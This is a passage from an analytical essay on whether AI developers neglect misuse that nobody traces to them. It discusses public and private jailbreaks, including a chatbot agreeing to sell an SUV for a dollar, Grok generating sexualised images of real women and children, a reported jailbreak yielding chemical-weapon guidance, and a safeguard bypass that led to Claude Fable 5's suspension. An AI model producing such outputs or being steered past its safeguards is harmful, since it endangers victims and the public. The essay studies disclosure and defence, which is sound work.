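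I find this plausible, but it weakens premise 3 less than it first appears to, because a reputation depends on what people have heard. A buyer who sincerely wants the safest supplier but judges safety by scandals will still favour a developer that controls its publicly visible failures over one that is better at stopping spies.

Insurers could in principle do better than individual victims, because an insurer that pays for hundreds of break-ins can see patterns that no single victim can. After paying a claim, it can often take the victim's place and sue whoever was responsible. It would still need the developers' logs to find out which model the attackers had used. It is much easier for the insurer to exclude AI-related losses from its policies, and such an exclusion applies whether the developer was careful or careless.

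Buyers who judge models by tests instead of incidents are the most serious challenge to premise 3. The AI Security Leaderboard's estimates of what it costs to break each model didn't depend on anyone tracing a crime. A bank that used such figures to choose a supplier would penalise weak safeguards before they had contributed to any known harm. To find out how many buyers do this, researchers could ask companies why they dropped a supplier, or compare a developer's contract renewals before and after it did badly in a published test.

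## What happens when a safeguard fails in public

Almost anyone can understand a screenshot of a chatbot failing, whereas a security test takes some training to understand. In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell a new SUV for one dollar and posted the conversation on X. The chat window displayed the words "Powered by ChatGPT". Nobody got a car at that price, but other visitors tried the chatbot and posted their own results, and the dealer took it down.

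People who saw that post knew whose model was involved and could repeat the trick, which produced more screenshots. They needed no expertise to see that the model had failed, since everyone knows an SUV costs more than a dollar. After a failure like this, a developer can expect questions from journalists, and perhaps from customers who wonder what the model might agree to on their own websites.

Screenshots of alleged hacking help are hard to judge. Within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the posted outputs and that others contained only general information already available to the public. A reader without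 a background in security can't tell who was right, or even which model wrote the text. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* describes such claims and disputes as being as predictable as the launches themselves. Many readers may therefore have stopped paying attention to them.

Premise 4, that people immediately connect casual public jailbreaks to a named model, is therefore most likely to hold for failures that a layperson can judge at a glance. Many of those failures are silly, but some do a great deal of harm.

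### Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, which xAI also owned. From late December 2025, users asked that account to alter photos of real women and children, for example by removing their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. Most users seem to have gotten these images just by asking, without a jailbreak.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) measured how quickly the practice grew. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. These figures cover images of every kind and don't show how many people saw each one. They also can't separate the effect of Musk's post from that of users copying one another, although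 every public request showed other users what to ask for.

Conger and colleagues estimate that at least 1.8 million of the images sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, also included images of men and children and covered a slightly longer period. It estimated a total of about 3 million, including more than 23,000 images of children. It based the figure for children on 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so the true number could easily be a few thousand higher or lower.

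Regulators reacted within days, and X changed Grok twice.

| Date (January 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain how it is protecting users |
| 8 January | X limits Grok's image-making on X to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok's account will no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothes, even for paying users, and that it will block such images in places where they are illegal |
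| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

Much of the pressure came from governments. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026). DW reported the restrictions of 14 January as a response to a global backlash. They also came after California's attorney general had opened an investigation and several countries had blocked Grok or begun inquiries (The Express Tribune, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) covers whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features.

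Market feedback may at first have rewarded the failure. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history. The announcement didn't mention the images, and other events may have contributed to the record, but a company watching only its traffic that week would have seen no reason to stop. The first restriction even gave people a new reason to subscribe. Some users and advertisers may have left later, as SpaceX feared.

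The restrictions mostly covered what Grok did in public. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. The app still undressed real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It made sense to deal with the public account first, because when Grok posts an altered picture under a woman's own photo, her friends and colleagues may see it, which is a large part of the harm. But someone who makes the same picture in private can still send it to them, and it will be harder for her to find out which model made it. This is close to what the argument predicts, since X restricted a harmful ability where outsiders could see it and, at least for a while, left it available in private.

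Ofcom was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October 2026, so X had changed Grok long before it knew whether Ofcom would fine it. This fits premise 5, since an expected penalty can be enough to make a company act.

### A private report to xAI

In October 2025, about three months before X restricted Grok, the researcher Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, using the address that xAI's bounty programme gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful replies, including partly blacked-out evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that he received only an automated reply.

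An unanswered email is weak evidence that xAI fixes what the public can see and ignores the rest, because xAI could have read the report and blocked the technique without replying. The AI Security Leaderboard's testers later broke Grok 4.5 cheaply, which suggests that xAI's safeguards were still weak but doesn't show whether the technique Barton-Cooper reported still worked.

If xAI did nothing, the lack of publicity may not have been the reason. An address like this probably gets a lot of junk, and a small team could miss one serious message. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention understaffing, disorganisation and the fear of leaving a record for a victim's lawyer as possible explanations. xAI might also have decided that the guidance wouldn't work, although it could have said so.

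The two failures differed in known harm as well as visibility. Grok's images had real victims and may have broken the law in several countries, while nobody is known to have used the reported jailbreak to hurt anyone. A company that cared only about harm already done would also have dealt with the images first.

Still, Mindgard had a similar experience with OpenAI until it went to the BBC. Publicity can give a researcher some leverage over a company that doesn't answer.

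Researchers can't safely use this leverage for the most dangerous findings. The BBC could describe Mindgard's violent images without putting anyone in much danger. But if Barton-Cooper had posted a working jailbreak for chemical weapons, he would have given it to everyone who wanted one. He could have announced the jailbreak and kept the details secret, but then outsiders would have had to take his word for it, and xAI could have disputed the claim, as Anthropic disputed Pliny's.

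I think this is a stronger reason than the unanswered email to expect a bias toward visible failures, because it holds even if developers aren't cynical. A well-meaning but understaffed company will still tend to work on whatever draws the loudest complaints, and responsible researchers have to be quietest about the worst jailbreaks.

### Claude Fable 5, from 9 June to 1 July 2026

A private report can also have enormous consequences if the sender knows the right people.

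Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos, because Anthropic considered its hacking skills too dangerous for the public. Fable's safeguards were supposed to make the model safe for everyone else. They included classifiers that blocked many harmless requests as a precaution.

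Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of those safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that other developers' models worried him too.

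At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whose idea the test was. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

On Friday 12 June, at 1 p.m. in Washington, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter that arrived shortly after 5 p.m. required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, less than four days after Fable's public release.

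In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had seen a demonstration in which Fable found a few minor, already known software flaws.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests that supported the company's claim that other models could find the same flaws. Some less capable models found them too, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these tests are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost no uplift. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's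 response was "way out of line" with the findings.

The government had a different concern. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, the flaws that Fable found mattered less than the gap in its safeguards, because another gap might let someone use abilities that only Mythos has. That worry is reasonable for an unusually capable model. Anthropic answers that the technique unlocked only tasks that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution, not the dangerous ones.

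The jailbreak was not the only factor. Herrera and Nolan describe months of bad relations between Anthropic and the administration, including a fight over a Pentagon contract. They also cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Amazon's finding may have been the occasion for a decision that some officials already wanted.

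The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. An attacker who wanted those flaws would therefore lose very little, while programmers with innocent requests would get a weaker model more often. The classifier might also stop some more dangerous requests that resemble the reported ones, which would partly justify giving those programmers a weaker model.

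This episode would be a poor example of markets punishing a casual public jailbreak, because a government imposed the penalty and learned of the finding by telephone rather than from a viral post. The finding concerned hacking, one of the serious kinds of misuse that developers supposedly neglect. Pliny also made public claims about the model, which led to a dispute in the trade press, but it was Amazon's private report that led to the model's removal.

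Customers lost access for 19 days, and some may have moved to a competitor. That would count as market feedback, but they would have been reacting to the suspension, not the jailbreak. The suspension came at a bad time for Anthropic, which had recently filed to go public.

The case supports the idea that developers respond to penalties. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a classifier against one reported technique that, by the company's own account, gave attackers no special advantage. It also announced a team to monitor the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock, and promised the government dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this should help against serious attackers. But the classifier targeted the technique that had drawn government pressure, and such pressure, like pressure from customers, can lead a developer to work on a minor problem.

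### Scoring a jailbreak that few people know about

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how bad the bypass was. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors rate a jailbreak by adding up four scores.

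- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. This is uplift under another name.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or tasks the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

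If a jailbreak provides no capability gain, it is rated CJS-0 and scoring stops. Amazon's finding would presumably have been rated CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and a textbook example of a common website flaw is CJS-0.

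Two jailbreaks that would let an attacker do the same things can still get different scores for ease and discoverability. Suppose, for simplicity, that all four scores run from 0 to 4. One technique is public and easy to use, while the other took a specialist months to find, is difficult to use, and is known only to the specialist and the developer.

| | Public and easy | Private and difficult |
|---|---|---|
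| Capability gain | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

I made up most of these scores, but the 0 follows from the draft, which gives no discoverability points to a technique that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The private technique scores about half as much as the public one, although both give an attacker the same abilities.

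If a developer learns at the same time of a public technique and a private one for bypassing a safeguard, it should probably start with the public one. More people can use it, since anybody can copy it from a website. The private one can wait a few days without much risk, provided that nobody else has found it.

But the developer can't know that. A trusted reporter's silence shows only that the reporter isn't spreading the technique. A spy agency can have specialists work for months and can hire people who are good at prompting, so the difficulty that lowers the score may hardly slow it down. A determined attacker also needs only one technique that works.

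Secrecy can make a jailbreak last longer, too. Suppose that 100 attackers copy a public technique and the developer blocks it after one day. Together they have had 100 attacker-days of use. A single attacker who finds another technique and tells nobody might use it for six months, or about 180 attacker-days. (The comparison changes if developers are slow, as they were with the universal jailbreak that TechRepublic described.)

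The draft partly remedies this by having the total set a minimum level, which assessors may raise. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons for raising it. The jailbreak may have produced something severe in itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. There may be no quick way to block the jailbreak. Or it may be much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

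The private technique could therefore still reach CJS-4. Anthropic's list is also open-ended, so an assessor could raise a score because a capable attacker might find the same technique. But nothing in the draft requires this, and a developer's own assessors may not want to do it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that people will doubt a scale run by the companies whose models it rates.

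Resilient Cyber's other criticism comes from experience with CVSS, the severity scale for software flaws. It cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. Security teams now also look at whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or are likely to soon. For jailbreaks, much of that evidence would be in developers' own logs. If a developer's investigators saw one spy use a technique that nobody else knew, that technique ought to be among the first the developer fixes.

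The draft's examples of reasons to raise a score don't include evidence of this kind. *Redeploying Fable 5* does mention active use, but its example is a jailbreak that is already having a devastating effect on power grids or banks, which would no longer be quiet misuse.

None of this helps with a technique that only an attacker knows, because nobody has reported it and so it has no score. At most, the scale can make developers quicker to fix techniques that researchers report to them privately, some of which attackers may also have found.

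### Reporting hacking jailbreaks and weapons jailbreaks

When Anthropic reopened Fable, it also introduced a way to report jailbreaks, but only those related to hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare it with the company's older programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anyone can report a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. The weapons programme does offer rewards, but researchers must apply to join and sign an agreement, and they don't see the criteria Anthropic uses to grade their work. They may not discuss a jailbreak outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

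Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the severity of the risk. The government had just forced Fable offline over hacking, so Anthropic needed to show that it took reports about hacking seriously. There had been no comparable crisis over weapons.

The timing supports them. Anthropic announced the hacking programme on 30 June, the day the export controls ended, in the same post that explained how it had dealt with Amazon's finding. The suspension very probably had something to do with the programme.

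The weapons programme may still have stayed closed because of its subject. When someone publishes a software flaw, the people who run the software can usually install a fix, but the human body can't be patched against nerve gas. Computer security also has decades of practice with publishing flaws after a delay, which works partly because defenders need the information as much as attackers do. With weapons, a few specialists may need it, and almost everyone else is better off without it.

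Secrecy about fixed jailbreaks is also partly justified, because a technique that no longer works on Claude may still work on another company's model. But the same risk is a reason to tell that company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether the current agreements allow researchers to do this. An agreement that prevented it would leave other models exposed.

They propose a narrower agreement that would keep the full prompts and harmful replies secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix and alert governments and other affected developers. They also want an independent body to receive reports. If Anthropic's only concern were keeping weapons information secret, it could accept most of this without giving a poisoner anything useful. Its actual terms are broader and also protect it from embarrassment, whether or not Anthropic intended this.

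A company can work hard on a problem and still prefer to keep its progress private, so Anthropic's secrecy about its work on weapons safeguards also isn't evidence of neglect. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* invites researchers to look for universal jailbreaks that get past its strongest classifiers. In an earlier round, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic asked them to attack classifiers it hadn't yet released.

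Evidence from other developers could help to separate the two explanations. If a developer that had never faced a crisis over hacking also accepted hacking reports openly and kept weapons reports secret, the subject of the reports would probably be the main reason for the difference. If developers opened their weapons-reporting programmes soon after a public scandal about weapons, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's explanation would look much stronger.

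## Spending against severe misuse that nobody has seen

No investigator has publicly traced an epidemic or a chemical attack to a chatbot, so no developer has lost customers over such an event. Some developers have still moved staff, paid for testing and annoyed paying users to make this kind of misuse harder. Anyone who thinks that spending leans toward visible failures has to explain why these developers made that effort.

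### What Fable 5's safeguards cost Anthropic

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it knew that the model's classifiers would block many harmless requests. Anthropic prohibits some hacking requests outright, such as writing ransomware. It calls others, such as developing exploits or moving through a network, "high-risk dual use", because both criminals and hired security testers do them. Fable blocks those too, since Anthropic can't yet tell which users have permission. Anthropic would prefer to allow debugging and hunting for flaws that other tools can already find, but the classifiers block some of that. A classifier that blocked only clear cases would miss dangerous requests that look borderline, so Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some harmless requests too. It gave Fable a wider safety margin than any earlier model.

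The rules for biology were even stricter. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, and the weaker Claude Opus answered them instead, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Someone paying for Anthropic's best public model could ask what a blood test meant and get an answer from Opus.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this switch happened in under 5% of sessions. Even that rate can disappoint many harmless users. If one session in 10,000 were dangerous and 400 in 10,000 triggered the switch, at least 399 of those 400 would be harmless.

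In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the hacking safeguards by moving people from other teams, whose previous work was dropped or passed to others. Anthropic also had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. VKTR reports that an outside bug bounty accounted for more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak.

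Fable also came with a rule that Anthropic would keep customers' data for 30 days, including data from businesses that had been using its models under zero retention. Anthropic wanted the data because a patient attacker can spread an operation over many sessions and accounts, none of which looks alarming alone. It said the rule "carries real costs for us with customers", though it didn't say how large they were.

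Anthropic's advertising also suffered, because independent test scores help to sell a model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable because it refused their prompts or passed them to Opus. On a test called ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Some testers also held back their private prompts because of the retention rule.

How much Anthropic sacrificed depends on the alternative. Releasing Fable unprotected would have made it more convenient to use and probably brought in more sales. But Anthropic writes that the alternative to a very broad biology classifier was to delay the model for weeks or months while it built a better one. Compared with that delay, blocking biology made money, because programmers and office workers could start paying for Fable in June.

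Some of the safeguards also protected Anthropic's own business. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists distillation among the requests that Fable handed to Opus. A rival that copies Claude through distillation can take Anthropic's customers, so any profit-seeking company would want to prevent such copying.

### Complaints about refusals

A programmer whose request Fable refuses knows at once which company to complain to, but someone whose files are safe because Fable refused to help an attacker never finds out. Market feedback therefore discourages safeguards against quiet misuse, and Anthropic has partly yielded to this pressure.

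The quickest retreat involved a restriction that covertly made Fable less useful for AI research. Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic had reversed the policy by the day after launch, according to Fortune (2026). The restriction wasn't a safeguard against criminals, but its reversal shows how fast this pressure works.

Anthropic took two months to revise its biology classifier. The version it retrained in August sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. The change may have reduced protection only slightly, since the new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic says it had always meant the first version to be temporary.

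The change to data retention is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's original reasons. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a new arrangement for business customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 customers helped design it, including many in regulated industries that found the 30-day rule difficult. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans it for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer. No Anthropic employee has to read anything.

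Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no retention at all. Yet Anthropic argues in the same announcement that checking each conversation separately and then discarding it is not enough to catch sophisticated misuse. By that reasoning, it accepted a gap in detection for these customers. The gap may be small, because a large bank is unlikely to be spying. An attacker using the bank's stolen key is more plausible, and Anthropic gives stolen credentials as one of its reasons for wanting to monitor traffic.

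Anthropic did keep many of its restrictions. It still blocks professional biology research on Fable, even though drug companies would presumably pay for that use. This would be hard to explain if only customer complaints mattered.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had even less to fear from its customers. The Chinese developer released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. After that, it would have no usage logs for private copies and no way to cut off the people running them. If an intruder used such a copy to hack a hospital, investigators would probably never learn which model had helped. They might suspect the wrong company, since style detectors tend to mistake the earlier Kimi K3's writing for Claude's.

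Moonshot still tried to make the model worse at hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the method. Moonshot found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws kept rising during training, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks, then compared the resulting model with one trained without the cuts.

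The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to find a way to run arbitrary code. The uncut version succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%.

Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills was modest. Kimi K3 had scored 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the cut, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3, and Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of that gain.

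Moonshot said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That aim is narrower than making the model harmless, and the cut looks better when judged by it. The cut kept Kimi from giving attackers a stronger model to download than DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test.

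The cut may not last, though. AISI studied open-weight protein models and found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked, but that further training by a user might undo the effect. Protein models differ from language models, but a determined attacker could try further training on Kimi too.

It is also unclear how much Moonshot gave up by reducing the model's hacking skills. By its own figures, the released model scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so the cuts don't seem to have made it uncompetitive. Moonshot also gained something by announcing the cuts, since most of the press coverage led with them. A company can get public credit for preventing misuse that would have stayed hidden, a kind of market feedback that the five premises leave out.

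### Which harms are hardest to get help with

AISI has found that models resist helping with a biological weapon better than they resist producing offensive text. We would expect the opposite if developers cared mainly about avoiding embarrassing screenshots.

AISI's researchers try to break developers' safeguards, often at the developers' invitation, and report what worked. They have done this with OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic for its "constitutional classifiers", which learn from a written list of what to allow and block. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) used the time his AISI team needed to break safeguards as a rough measure of their strength. On one model, the team took about five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

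Davies connects this to a common pattern at launches, where a developer's documents describe a robust model and then people post its toxic outputs on Twitter. Both can be accurate, because the developer has focused on protecting against a small set of dangerous requests and left its other protections comparatively weak. A developer that cared most about screenshots would have focused on preventing those toxic outputs instead.

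Safeguards don't simply improve as models get smarter. In a competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. Davies attributes the large gains in safeguards to deliberate investment. Between two models released six months apart, the time needed for a biological jailbreak rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours.

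The thirtyfold difference in jailbreaking time, between ten minutes and five hours, doesn't mean that the developer spent thirty times as much on defense, because biological misuse is a fairly narrow subject and may be cheaper to defend against. A model that takes longer to jailbreak isn't necessarily safe either. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 it announced an automated way to produce them against the best-defended systems.

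So protection doesn't seem to depend on how visible the misuse is, at least at the developer whose model Davies described. Whether it tracks severity depends on how severity is defined. A deadly virus could kill an enormous number of people at once, while fraud hurts people one at a time. But the losses from fraud can add up, and it is often quiet, as in the case of the dating-app customers.

Fraud appears to get less protection of this kind. Anthropic lists fraud and scams without malware, general financial crime, and cryptocurrency theft as outside the scope of Fable's hacking classifiers. It says that separate classifiers handle some of these subjects but doesn't specify which. Neither Davies nor the AI Security Leaderboard gives a separate figure for how hard it is to get help with fraud or a covert influence campaign. In 2026, AISI published a method for measuring how much models can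 assist with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which is different from measuring how well their safeguards hold.

Weaker blocking of scams and propaganda wouldn't prove that companies neglect them, either. A recipe for nerve gas looks dangerous wherever it appears, but a scammer's love letter looks like anyone else's, and a paid propagandist's article may read like an ordinary opinion piece. The evidence of wrongdoing is usually in the account or in what happens afterwards, so it makes sense to fight these harms with investigators. The threat reports show that Anthropic and OpenAI do this, and a comparison based only on jailbreaks would miss that work.

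### Differences between developers

The leading chatbots' safeguards differ considerably. If market feedback decided how much developers spent on safeguards, they ought to be roughly alike, because customers can choose among all these chatbots.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says its testers split known jailbreaks into building blocks and used software to recombine them into several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one. They put the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 at $58 across all the subjects tested and $24 for hacking alone.

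The *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using American school grades. Seven experts judged the companies for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks.

| Developer | Model tested in July 2026 | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak | Overall grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | None found below $14,000 | C+ (2.66) |
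| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | None found below $14,000 | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 | C (2.01) |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | $58 | F (0.65) |

Both measures put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of Google, with xAI last, but they differ on how far behind Google is. Google's grade is close to OpenAI's, while OpenAI's model was at least 45 times as expensive to break as Google's. The grades cover governance, transparency and much else besides misuse, and the panel used evidence only up to 3 June, before Fable came out. A buyer would therefore learn little from the grades about how well a model resists an attacker.

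Meta received a D+, the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received an F. Most companies did worse on "existential safety" than on "current harms", and none did better. The existential category largely concerns keeping control of future AI systems, which is a different problem from stopping today's criminals, so the lower scores don't necessarily show a preference for visible problems.

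xAI fits the argument much better than Anthropic does. After the scandal over Grok's images in January, X restricted what Grok would do in public. Six months later, Grok 4.5 was still the cheapest of the four models to turn into a hacker's assistant. Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The conclusion about misdirected spending could be roughly right for xAI and wrong for Anthropic, in which case the interesting question is what makes the two companies different.

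### Why a developer might pay

The obvious explanation is that some people at these companies don't want their models to help anyone commit mass murder. Anthropic itself gives this sort of reason, writing that misuse of Fable in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". Moonshot's cut also fits this explanation, since hardly anyone would have traced the harm. But concern for victims ought to extend to victims of fraud, and there is evidently a limit to what companies will give up for it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

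Fear of a single traced catastrophe would produce a similar pattern, with more spending on preventing weapons misuse than on preventing harms that nobody traces. Anthropic had particular reason to fear one in June, because it had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before it released Fable. But Google's parent company, Alphabet, is larger and could pay more in damages before going bankrupt. By Shavell's reasoning it should be at least as careful, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was cheap to break. Google may have judged that this model couldn't help much with a catastrophe, which would make weaker safeguards reasonable. Fear of being traced is also a poor explanation for Moonshot, because releasing weights publicly makes tracing so unlikely.

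A developer's treatment of ordinary break-ins could in principle show which of the two motives it has, because a developer driven only by fear would neglect them. Fable's classifiers do block techniques used in ordinary break-ins, such as guessing passwords and moving from one computer to the next. But attacks on power grids use many of the same techniques, so a company worried only about power grids might build the same classifiers.

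Expected regulation should affect every developer that sells in the same countries. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated longer safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. That looks like a response to the law, but expected regulation doesn't explain a more than hundredfold difference in the cost of breaking their models, unless some companies expect regulators to read the documents and never test the safeguards.

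Relations with governments differ more from company to company. A developer trying to please officials would concentrate its safeguards on hacking and weapons, let officials test them, and do more after a dispute with them. Anthropic did the first two before launching Fable, and made further promises after the government forced it to suspend the model.

Moonshot had its own reasons to please governments. In July 2026, the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips. NIST reports that joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart the same month had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. A week before the K3.1 announcement, China proposed to ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware. Moonshot had probably decided to remove the data before the proposal, since retraining takes time, but it may have known the rules were coming.

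It is hard to tell whether developers are responding to government pressure or to fear of a catastrophe, because officials and shareholders worry about much the same catastrophes. Fraud might help separate the two motives. If a government began to press developers hard about romance scams, and developers improved their safeguards against scams while the number of scams traced to models stayed low, government pressure would be the better explanation for the improvement.

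### What developers don't publish

No developer reports what it spends on safeguards by type of harm, and the details that Anthropic has disclosed aren't enough to work out those figures. Doubling a team could mean adding five people or five hundred. Three thousand hours of expert testing at $200 an hour would cost $600,000, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. The largest costs may be the computing power for classifiers that read every message and the sales lost to refusals and data retention.

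Even a developer's full accounts would need careful interpretation. It might spend less on stopping fraud because it doesn't care, because investigators are cheaper than classifiers, or because another million dollars would barely reduce the number of scams. Some safeguards also work against several harms at once, so accountants would have to divide their cost somewhat arbitrarily.

Changes over time would be more informative than a single year's total. Suppose a developer published the staff and computing power it assigned each quarter to preventing weapons development, hacking, fraud, influence campaigns and embarrassing output. If it sharply increased the resources for preventing embarrassing output after a scandal and cut the staff working to prevent hacking, that would be direct evidence of the diversion the argument describes. If the anti-hacking staff kept growing through the scandal,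 that would be strong evidence against the argument for that developer.

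## Whether better tracing would change what developers do

If developers neglect quiet misuse because nobody traces it to them, better tracing should make them spend more on preventing it. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, but researchers have measured how companies in other industries responded when outsiders traced or published their failings.

### Publishing who sends spam

The best-controlled evidence concerns spam. More than 90% of it comes from computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, so an organisation whose network sends a lot of spam probably has weak security. Most of the harm is to people outside the organisation, so it has little reason to fix the problem.

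He, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Cybersecurity Policies Design and Evaluation*, randomly divided 7,919 American organisations into three matched groups. They left the first group alone and emailed each organisation in the second a private report with its spam volume, its rank among similar organisations and the addresses of the machines responsible. Each organisation in the third group received the same kind of report, plus a notice that anyone could look up its results on a public website. They sent the emails in January and March 2014.

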